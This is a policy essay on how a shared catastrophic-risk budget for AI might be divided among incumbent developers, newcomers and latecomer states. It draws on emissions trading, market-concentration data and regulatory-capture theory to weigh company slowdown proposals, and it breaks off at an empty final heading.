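# Reserving catastrophic risk allowances for new AI developers and latecomer states

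## What is a catastrophic risk allowance, and why might newcomers find none left?

A catastrophic risk allowance permits its holder to impose a stated amount of catastrophic risk on the rest of the world while developing artificial intelligence (AI). Catastrophic risk here means the annual probability of a disaster of a stated size, such as one that kills a very large number of people. A government or a treaty would first set a risk budget, the total catastrophic risk that all covered developers together may impose in a period, and then distribute it as allowances. The idea comes from emissions trading systems, in which a government caps total pollution, issues allowances up to the cap and lets firms trade them.

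If the authority divides the whole budget among the developers and states already active at the time, the incumbents, it leaves nothing for those that come later. These include new entrants, meaning developers that begin after the division, and latecomer states, meaning states that had no advanced AI development of their own when it took place. The authority could avoid this by reserving part of the budget for them, which would leave less for the incumbents.

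### From risk limits to a risk budget

Other dangerous industries have used numerical risk limits for decades. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gathered these figures as possible models for companies building the most capable general-purpose AI. They call such a limit a risk threshold, meaning a statement of how likely and how severe a harm may be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

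AI companies were mostly using capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as guide someone towards a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they are only a proxy for it, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore wanted companies to set risk thresholds and derive capability thresholds from them. They also wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them, because there are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement, and a company that faces a limit has a reason to estimate low. These problems are more serious in an allowance scheme, where allowances are measured in estimated risk.

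The aviation and nuclear limits are rates, set per flight-hour or per plant-year, so if flying doubles, the number of accidents allowed doubles too. A new airline therefore doesn't reduce the number allowed to existing airlines, and the question of reserving a share for newcomers doesn't arise.

US risk limits for rocket launches come a little closer to a budget. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with a risk of 40 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the other hazards would have failed the old test but would pass the new one, because a combined limit allows more risk from one hazard when there is less from the others.

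*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, pools risk in the same way inside one AI developer. It starts from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then treats the tolerance as a budget that the developer may "spend" across its models' capabilities. A firm that cares most about coding could give more of its budget to the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, leaving less for other risks.

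Each part of the budget then becomes a pair of tests. In their fictional illustration, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must reach a particular level of cyber security, because experts estimate through modelling that this level keeps the yearly risk of large economic damage under 1%. If the developer cannot reach that level, it pauses development until it can. An allowance for catastrophic risk would presumably work the same way, as a ceiling on an estimated probability. A developer could get under it with stronger safeguards or less capable models.

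This framework is ambiguous about whether the limit on risk applies to all developers together or to each one separately. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, and they think regulators should set it through a democratic process. Yet they describe a budget that each developer has. The two readings give the same limit when there is only one developer. But if society accepts a risk of 100 in a million per year and five developers each treat that figure as their own budget, the total risk is nearly 500 in a million per year.

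A budget that covers all developers removes the ambiguity, and it changes who loses when someone wants more. Within one company, a manager who wants more room for coding takes it from another project, so the same company both loses and gains. Between companies, the loss falls on a rival, or on a company that does not exist yet and has no one to object on its behalf.

Koessler and colleagues left open whether a company's threshold should take account of the risk from its competitors' systems. They worried that if it did, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. A shared budget also settles this question, because every competitor's risk counts toward the common total from the start.

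### Adding the risks up

Let p₁ be the chance that the first developer causes the disaster in a given year, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. The year passes safely only if every developer avoids disaster. If their risks are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances of safety, and the total risk is whatever remains:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

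For two developers, the combined risk is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. When both risks are small, the last term is negligible. If each developer's risk is 20 in a million, the sum is 40 in a million and the last term is 4 in ten billion. An authority can therefore add allowances much as it adds tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Adding the risks together is inaccurate when they are large. If five developers each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the sum is 100%, while the formula gives a 67% chance of at least one disaster. The sum never understates that chance, so the error is on the safe side. Correlated risks raise other difficulties.

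One unit of risk here means a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year. Five developers with 20 units each impose a total of 99.996 units by the exact formula, or 100 by addition.

As long as every holder stays within its allowance, how the units are divided makes practically no difference to safety, so the case for favouring incumbents or newcomers has to rest on competition, fairness or incentives. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) shows that when a fixed sum of risk is distributed over the successive steps of a single AI agent, an equal split gives the strongest guarantee that the whole chain succeeds, under a condition on how the steps depend on one another. The same algebra holds for developers, but the advantage of an equal split is negligible at these magnitudes. One developer holding all 100 units imposes exactly 100 units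 of risk, while five equal holders together impose 99.996.

The unit of an allowance needs a scope in time, territory and causation, as Koessler and colleagues point out for any threshold. A twelve-month window suits the business calendar, but it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build. The territory probably has to be the whole world, because AI companies sell everywhere. The authority would also need a rule for which harms count as caused by the model.

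### Five incumbents and a sixth developer

This example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of how risky AI is or how much risk anyone should accept. An authority caps catastrophic risk from AI at 1 in 10,000 per year and divides that into 100 units. Five incumbents receive 20 units each, which leaves none for a sixth developer that later applies to start work and needs 10.

| Response | Each incumbent holds | Newcomer holds | Total |
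|---|---|---|---|
| Exceed the cap | 20 | 10 | 110 |
| Cut existing shares equally | 18 | 10 | 100 |
| Require a purchase | 20, less whatever it sells | 10, if anyone sells | 100 |
| Refuse entry | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Reserve 10 units from the outset | 18 | 10 | 100 |

Letting one newcomer exceed the cap raises the total only to 110 units, or about 1 in 9,100 per year. But if every newcomer gets an exception, the cap becomes a rate like the one in aviation, and the total rises with the number of developers. Cutting incumbents' shares keeps the total fixed, but incumbents have already planned their models and safeguards around 20 units and will fight the cut. Requiring the newcomer to buy units makes it dependent on the firms it hopes to compete with. Refusing the newcomer also keeps the total fixed, but closes the industry to new developers.

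With a reserve, the authority withholds 10 units on the first day and gives the incumbents 18 each. Once the newcomer has its 10, everyone holds what they would hold after a cut, but the incumbents have nothing to give back because they never had the other two units, and they never built anything that relied on them.

Until someone claims the reserve, 10 units of permitted activity go unused, which makes the public slightly safer but means slightly less AI from the incumbents. A reserve of this size is also enough for only one such applicant. A seventh developer would find no allowance left, just as the sixth would have without the reserve.

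Better safeguards would ease the shortage for newcomers but might not end it. If an incumbent cuts its real risk from 20 units to 15, it frees five units of its allowance, but it still owns them and can keep them, use them later or sell them.

### Ways of handing out a fixed total

Whether a newcomer gets any allowances depends partly on how the authority first distributes them. Under grandfathering, the authority gives them away free in proportion to past activity. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write the rule as A = γ × H, where A is a firm's allowance, H is its historical emissions and γ is a factor below 1 that tightens the scheme over time. A newcomer has no historical emissions, so its allowance is zero whatever the value of γ.

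In an auction, the authority sells allowances to the highest bidders. A newcomer can bid without any record of past activity if it has the money.

A set-aside is any part of a cap or a sale that the authority keeps for a named group. A new-entrant reserve is a set-aside that the authority withholds from incumbents and gives to new entrants who apply. Emissions schemes in Europe and the United States have kept such reserves.

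Another option is to give up the fixed total, so that newcomers never run out of room. Bornstein and Bedi describe credit programmes in which any firm, including a new one, earns credits it can sell if it pollutes less than a baseline. These programmes don't cap total emissions, so emissions can rise as the industry grows. That may be tolerable for pollution, but a similar rise in total risk would defeat the purpose of limiting the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

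### Has anyone set a shared risk budget for AI?

No government or treaty appears to have set a limit on the AI industry's total catastrophic risk. Existing rules work company by company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how both the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB-53 law rely on safety frameworks that each developer writes for itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks, and all twelve received less than 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover published commitments, which may differ from what companies do in private. Still, a regulator trying to add up the risk the industry accepts today would have hardly any figures to use.

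Developers also use different risk categories, which can't be added together. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares several developers' frameworks. One sorts systems into low risk, risk identified and high risk, while another has four numbered levels of safeguards.

Practice has moved less than Koessler and colleagues hoped in 2024. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that capability thresholds were the most common approach in company frameworks, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found the same. Ziosi and colleagues also report that methods for combining a single developer's different risks into one verdict remain underdeveloped, and they list the accumulation of risk across the industry as an open problem. They explain that developers often judge a new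 model by the risk it adds to what earlier or rival models already pose, so the total can grow unnoticed because each addition looks small. This is about as good a reason for a shared risk budget as the literature offers, although Ziosi and colleagues do not propose one.

When the phrase "risk budget" appears in recent technical work, it tends to mean something smaller. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, give one AI system a budget made up of separate limits for its data, its hardware and its models. The calculation resembles the sum above, but the budget is not shared between developers.

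Proposals that do apply across developers limit computing power instead of risk. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning any AI system above an agreed amount of computation. The cap applies to each system separately, so a newcomer may use as much computation per system as everyone else without needing part of another developer's share.

Bornstein and Bedi's proposal for AI is the most similar scheme. Each year, a governing body would give companies free allowances that they could trade. The allowances would cover the power used to run models for customers, not to train them, and the aims are to lower energy use and improve access for small firms. Each company's allocation would depend on its own output, so the total could change when a new company enters. Power can also be measured with a meter, whereas Koessler and colleagues regard even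 the computation used to train a model as a very imperfect proxy for its risk.

Reserving risk allowances for newcomers is therefore a design question, and there is no track record to consult. The arguments have to rely on analogies, chiefly to emissions trading and to treaties that had to make room for latecomer states. In most of those cases, people could count what they were sharing.

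## Would a fixed AI risk budget lock in today's leading developers?

In September 2026 several heads of large AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, said they supported slowing AI development. Smaller companies replied that a slowdown would cement the leaders' advantage. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reported their objections, most of which were about a freeze. A risk budget is different from a freeze, and whether it locks in the leaders depends on who holds the allowances.

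A government that wants to limit AI could freeze the training of new models, cap how capable a model may be, limit how fast the frontier (the most capable models at any given time) advances, or divide a risk budget into shares. These limits have very different effects on a developer that is behind.

### What each limit does to a developer six months behind

Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 100 on an invented scale and the frontier currently rises by one point a month, so a follower six months behind scores 94. The table gives the leader's score first and the follower's second. The freeze lasts all year, the ceiling is 103, the speed limit halves the frontier's pace, and the follower holds no share of the budget.

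| Limit | Today | After 6 months | After 12 months | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 94 | 106 / 100 | 112 / 106 | 6 |
| Freeze on all training | 100 / 94 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 94 | 6 |
| Ceiling on capability | 100 / 94 | 103 / 100 | 103 / 103 | 0 |
| Speed limit on the frontier | 100 / 94 | 103 / 100 | 106 / 106 | 0 |
| Fully divided risk budget | 100 / 94 | up to 106 / 94 | up to 112 / 94 | up to 18 |

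A freeze keeps the follower six points behind the leader and delays the date it reaches the leader's current score of 100 from month 6 to month 18. For that extra year, the leader sells the best model available and nobody may train a better one. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed a similar halt. She wants the United States and China to negotiate a stop to training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI stays under human control. That halt would have no fixed end date, so a follower couldn't plan for when it lifts.

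With a ceiling, the leader reaches 103 in month 3 and has to stop. The follower reaches the same level in month 9, and the two then compete on price and service. A developer starting from nothing can reach it later still, as it could under Miotti's proposed global compute cap.

A limit on how fast AI capabilities can advance also helps followers, provided it binds only the leading developers. Suppose the leader is at 100 points on a capability scale, the follower is at 94, and each gains a point a month. If the authority halves only the leader's pace, the follower catches up in month 12. But if it halves everyone's pace, the gap stays at six points and the follower needs 12 months to reach 100 instead of six.

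The follower may also slow down because the leader has. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), copy methods the leaders have already proved, and buy training data months later at a lower price. ChinaTalk puts them six to seven months behind the American frontier and estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If the leader's slowdown cut the follower's pace to three-quarters of a point a month, the follower would not catch up until month 24.

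How the leaders are slowed also matters. According to ChinaTalk, limiting their computing power would probably shrink American labs' lead but not eliminate it, because each step up in capability requires a multiple of the computing power of the last. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs, which alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, a lab that gave up half its computing power would lose a little over three months.

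A rule that makes the leading developers wait longer to release finished models would leave their lead about the same or widen it. They would keep building in private, and the followers would have only older models to learn from.

Under a fully divided risk budget, the outcome depends on whether the follower was there when the authority handed out the shares. A follower with 20 units can keep training as long as its risk stays within 20, and it may overtake the leader. A follower with no units can't train, so it stays at 94 while the leader continues, and after a year the gap may have grown from six points to 18. That is worse for the follower than a freeze, which would stop the leader too. If the rules also cover running existing models, the follower has to leave the market.

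Eighteen points is the upper limit. The leader must keep its own risk within 20 units as its models become more capable, which it can do only if its safeguards improve just as fast. If they don't, the leader stays near 100 as well.

A full budget excludes safe newcomers along with risky ones. Suppose a newcomer could provide the same service as an incumbent while imposing one unit of risk instead of 20. If it replaced that incumbent, the total would fall from 100 units to 81. But the authority has no unit left to give it, so the newcomer can't replace the riskier developer unless an incumbent agrees to sell it one. A ceiling or a speed limit would let the newcomer start.

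### Which limit the critics have in mind

David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thinks freezing that gap would make it hard to compete just as both companies consider going public. He is describing almost exactly the freeze in the table. His objection does not apply to a ceiling, or to a speed limit that binds only the leaders, because either would give his institute a chance to catch up.

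Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto start-up Cohere, objected to a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown". He is right that a speed limit on every developer would leave the gap between leaders and followers in place. He added that a slowdown would favour the few labs with the most computing power, capital and distribution. That would be partly true even under a ceiling, because a follower with an equally good model would still have fewer customers and less hardware to serve them.

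A separate objection is that developers would be coordinating privately. Four consumers have made a similar complaint in a US federal court, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development. The objection would not apply if a government or treaty set the budget, although companies could still lobby over the shares.

Perplexity, a San Francisco AI company, said scepticism is warranted whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. That concern is about motives, which need separate evidence. Applied to the limits themselves, the same scepticism is most warranted when incumbents receive the whole budget free, and least warranted when the limit is a ceiling at a level they have already reached.

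Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that when powerful incumbents lock up a market, their rivals must either sell themselves to an incumbent or close. He was talking about a freeze, but the warning fits a full budget better, because during a freeze a rival can still undercut the leaders with the model it has. If the budget covers running models, a developer with no allowance can't do even that, and joining an incumbent may be the only way for its staff to keep working on advanced AI.

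Bellamy's institute and Cohere already train models, so they might well be among the incumbents if an authority divided a budget today. They would then worry about the size of their share, because grandfathering gives a small developer a small allowance. A reserve for new entrants would not increase that share. It would help only developers that start later or are still too small for the rules to cover.

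### How open the frontier is without a budget

A budget can only lock out developers that would otherwise have entered the market, so the lock-in claim also depends on how many enter. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best performance at a given price rose from two to eight over three years, and a developer typically stays in that group for only a few months. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

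These figures overstate how many developers compete at the top, because a company can join the group of eight by charging low prices. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" and attributes this to high entry costs.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's market share and adds the results:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

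On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a score of 1,149 for the use of frontier models in July 2026, about the same as nine equal firms. The largest provider had 19% of use. When he counted the models each developer released in 2025 instead, the score was about 490.

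The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that sends programmers' requests to many companies' models. People who use only one company's model have little reason to use OpenRouter, so the figure probably understates how concentrated the market is.

The same index rises sharply when developers are grouped by country. Akimitsu's score went from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure is provisional. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China, so a treaty that froze the budget around today's holders would shut out other countries more than it would shut out other companies in the United States and China.

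### How quickly recent entrants caught up

Three recent challengers, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, started in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capability score, which allows a rough comparison of the three companies.

Elon Musk's xAI took about two years to catch up with OpenAI. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, scored 147.4, level with the 147.3 of o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook both in August with a score of 150.

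DeepSeek, a Chinese company, needed less time to get close but has found it harder to keep up. In January 2025 its R1 model rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, scored 146.5, slightly below OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, while OpenAI's newest model that December scored 153.7.

Moonshot, also Chinese, took about three years. In April 2026 its Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below the model OpenAI had released in December. Its next model, Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose the tests, so the comparison may favor K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also describes K3 as a rival to the American models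 on key tests, and notes that Amodei had said only ten weeks earlier that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

Good test scores don't necessarily bring customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. They think Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, are different because both can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If so, followers have only recently begun to threaten the leaders' business.

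Many of these followers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

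Release dates probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. ChinaTalk adds about two months to it, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

A six-month lag is therefore a realistic starting point for the timelines above. It also shows that developers can follow close behind the leaders fairly easily, though overtaking them is much rarer.

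### What it costs to enter

xAI caught up with the leading developers largely by spending on computation. Epoch AI estimates that training its Grok 4 model took seven to eight times as much computation as training OpenAI's GPT-5. The estimates for both models are speculative, but the gap between them is large. By Epoch's rough figures, DeepSeek's R1, in contrast, used perhaps a tenth as much computation as OpenAI's o1.

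Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference through efficiency. They could invent better methods faster, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first would let them overtake the leaders, and the essay finds little reason to expect it. Inventing methods takes many experiments, and AI companies use more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. The leaders can also pay more for researchers. Copying helps both sides because the leaders also read the followers' papers.

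Distillation favours followers. The essay's guess is that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it, and that computing power remains the biggest factor in who competes at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

The OECD reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and it cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. A single data centre for a leading developer will soon cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer can rent hardware instead, but usually from companies that also develop AI or have invested in the newcomer's rivals.

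In May 2023, a leaked memo by a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a significant barrier against competitors. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argued instead that the barriers to building the most advanced general-purpose models were substantial. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading companies but also large economies of scale and scope, which may push the market towards fewer firms over time. The number of developers has grown since then, so the count doesn't show the concentration these economists feared. The market could still become concentrated, because a large cost advantage may take several generations of models to weaken rivals.

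It may also be getting harder for newcomers to catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training on the outputs of leading models. ChinaTalk reports that China has relied most heavily on American models in coding, where Xiaomi, a phone maker that now trains its own models, collected customers' coding sessions. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99%, although it expects some to find ways around them. If the measures hold, followers will have to pay for more of their own research, which will make entry harder even without a risk budget.

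### How much exclusion a budget would add

A risk budget would make little difference to most would-be frontier developers, because they can't afford to reach the frontier anyway. A start-up with $50 million won't train a rival to GPT-5.6, with or without an allowance. A full budget would newly exclude only developers with enough money, or enough skill at following the leaders, to get past the cost barrier.

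Only a handful of latecomers have become leading AI developers, but they matter a great deal to competition. If a worldwide authority had divided the whole budget among active developers at the end of 2022, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot would all have arrived too late for a share. If it had done so in January 2024, it would have left out at least 38 of the 47 developers that the OECD counted in April 2026, though many of those may be too small to need an allowance.

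Cost is a less rigid barrier than a full risk budget, because a newcomer can raise more money, find a cheaper method or settle for being a few months behind. The cost of any given level of capability also falls over time. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less, so a developer that can't afford today's frontier may be able to afford the same capability next year. But if the risk budget is full and the rules still treat that capability as dangerous, a developer without an allowance will still be shut out, however cheap the model has become.

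How much a fixed budget would protect today's leaders depends on which countries it covers. A purely American budget would have protected the American leaders by keeping out xAI, a new American rival, but it would not have kept out the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot unless it also covered foreign models sold in the United States. A treaty that included China could have stopped all three.

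A budget could make competition closer among the developers that do hold allowances. If a leader has used all its units and needs better safeguards before it can go further, other holders can catch up, much as they would under a ceiling. The five incumbents in the earlier example might become more evenly matched than they are today, but no other developer would be allowed to join them. Their allowances would score 2,000 on the concentration index, above the US agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market. If a sixth developer received the ten reserved units, the score would fall to 1,720. The comparison is loose because these are shares of permitted risk, not sales, but the authority would be setting by rule something close to the concentration that competition agencies try to prevent.

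Some exclusion may be worth accepting. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* also warned that competition could push developers to race to release unsafe models, and a risk budget is partly meant to prevent that. But the budget would do this just as well without giving every allowance to incumbents, and giving them every allowance would shut out the few newcomers that could afford to enter the market.

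## Do leading AI companies favour limits because limits keep rivals out?

If an authority gave the whole risk budget free to existing companies, it would shield them from newcomers. Some critics say the leading companies want limits for this reason. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

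Sacks was making a claim about motive, but a company's motive for proposing a limit doesn't determine whether the limit shuts out rivals. Even a company that sincerely fears a catastrophe can propose one that does. The effect on rivals matters more than the motive when an authority decides whether to hold back part of a risk budget for newcomers. Motive still matters, because regulators will depend on incumbents for risk estimates and advice on where to set the limits.

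### What economists expect of regulated firms

In September 2026 President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points to the economist George Stigler's answer in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under and shape it to their own benefit. Stigler thought an influential industry would rarely ask for cash, because new firms would enter to share the subsidy, and would instead ask for control over entry. His examples included the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

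James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975) that firms also care about the form of a rule. They compared a pollution tax with a quota that achieves the same reduction. The quota makes firms cut output together, much as a cartel would, and the firms keep the gain from the higher price. Under the tax, the government collects that money. Polluters should therefore prefer quotas, provided no new firms can enter.

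An invented example shows how much entry matters. Five steelmakers each sell 20 tonnes at a price of 10, which just covers their costs. If total output falls to 90 tonnes, the price rises to 12.

| Rule | Total output | Price | Each incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Quota of 18 tonnes each, no entry | 90 | 12 | 36 |
| Same quota, but a newcomer sells 10 tonnes outside it | 100 | 10 | 0 |
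| Quota of 16 tonnes each, with 10 reserved for a newcomer | 90 | 12 | 32 |
| Tax of 2 per tonne | 90 | 12 | 0 after tax |

A reserve inside the quota reduces the incumbents' profit from 36 to 32, while a newcomer outside the quota eliminates it. Firms that wanted a quota for the profit would therefore dislike a reserve, but they would dislike an exemption for newcomers much more. A risk budget is less restrictive than a steel quota, because a developer with better safeguards can sell more AI without using more of its allowance. The same logic still applies wherever safeguards are expensive.

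A rule can help some firms even if it doesn't limit anyone's output. Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick argued in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982) that a firm gains when a rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's costs. They tested this with share prices. Investors bid up the shares of US textile companies around the time limits on cotton dust were introduced, and those of copper, lead and zinc smelting companies after a 1973 Supreme Court decision made it harder to build polluting plants in areas with clean air. On this theory, an industry will split over regulation, and the firms that can comply most cheaply will support it.

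Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) adds the people who want a rule for moral reasons. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from the bans because their legal competitors had to close. Yandle expected rules to last when both groups support them. We therefore can't infer from the Baptists' sincerity whether there are bootleggers as well, and a single company can be both. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies the phrase to AI limits, although it allows that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions.

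### What the companies have asked for

Sam Altman gave the critics an early example in May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence of a developer that broke safety rules. A licence is a barrier to entry, but a lower one than a fully divided risk budget. Unless the agency caps the number of licences, a newcomer that meets the standard can get one without taking one from another developer. Altman also said he didn't want the rules to burden start-ups or open-source developers.

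Anthropic's proposals became stricter over time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that the company had focused on measures such as transparency laws because the dangers were not yet clear enough to design stronger rules. He now wanted mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

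His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the essay's plan. Frontier companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would then try to coordinate with other countries, including China.

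Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. The American Conservative made nearly the opposite case, that AI companies are losing money and want relief from the cost of racing. It noted that OpenAI's losses were growing even as its revenue rose, and that a slowdown would let the company spend less without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake it. Either account could be true. But if both profits and losses count as evidence of a selfish motive, a company's finances don't help much in judging whether it has one.

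Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation and rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe the five in detail:

- Companies would assess the risk of a new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
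- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and regulators could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement.
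- Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that had passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The rules would cover frontier companies but not smaller ones. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but he doesn't specify values for those thresholds.

The waiting period would probably slow the leader more than its followers. Suppose the leader from the earlier example produces a much better model every 180 days and immediately uses it to build the next. If the wait added its full 60 to 90 days to each cycle, the leader's pace would fall by a quarter to a third. A follower six months behind that kept its own pace would catch up in 18 to 24 months. The real effect would be smaller, because the leader's researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

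OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough to pass each capability threshold. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

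One of those details is the measure used to set the thresholds. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. A standard based on one incumbent's measure could suit that company's methods and make it harder for a newcomer with different methods to prove compliance. OpenAI does say that the standards must accommodate different technical approaches and that it wants many companies to succeed.

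Neither plan sets a fixed total of risk or divides one into shares, and no leading AI company appears to have publicly asked for such a budget. This counts against the simplest version of the moat claim. Buchanan and Tullock's theory implies that the most valuable limit for incumbents would be a quota given to them free and closed to newcomers. Under a capability threshold, a newcomer could advance as far as the leaders without having to obtain anything from them. Perhaps the companies never considered a budget, or thought they couldn't get one. Still, critics who say that the leaders want a budget to protect themselves have to infer this from proposals for other kinds of limit.

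### Why the antitrust request raised suspicion

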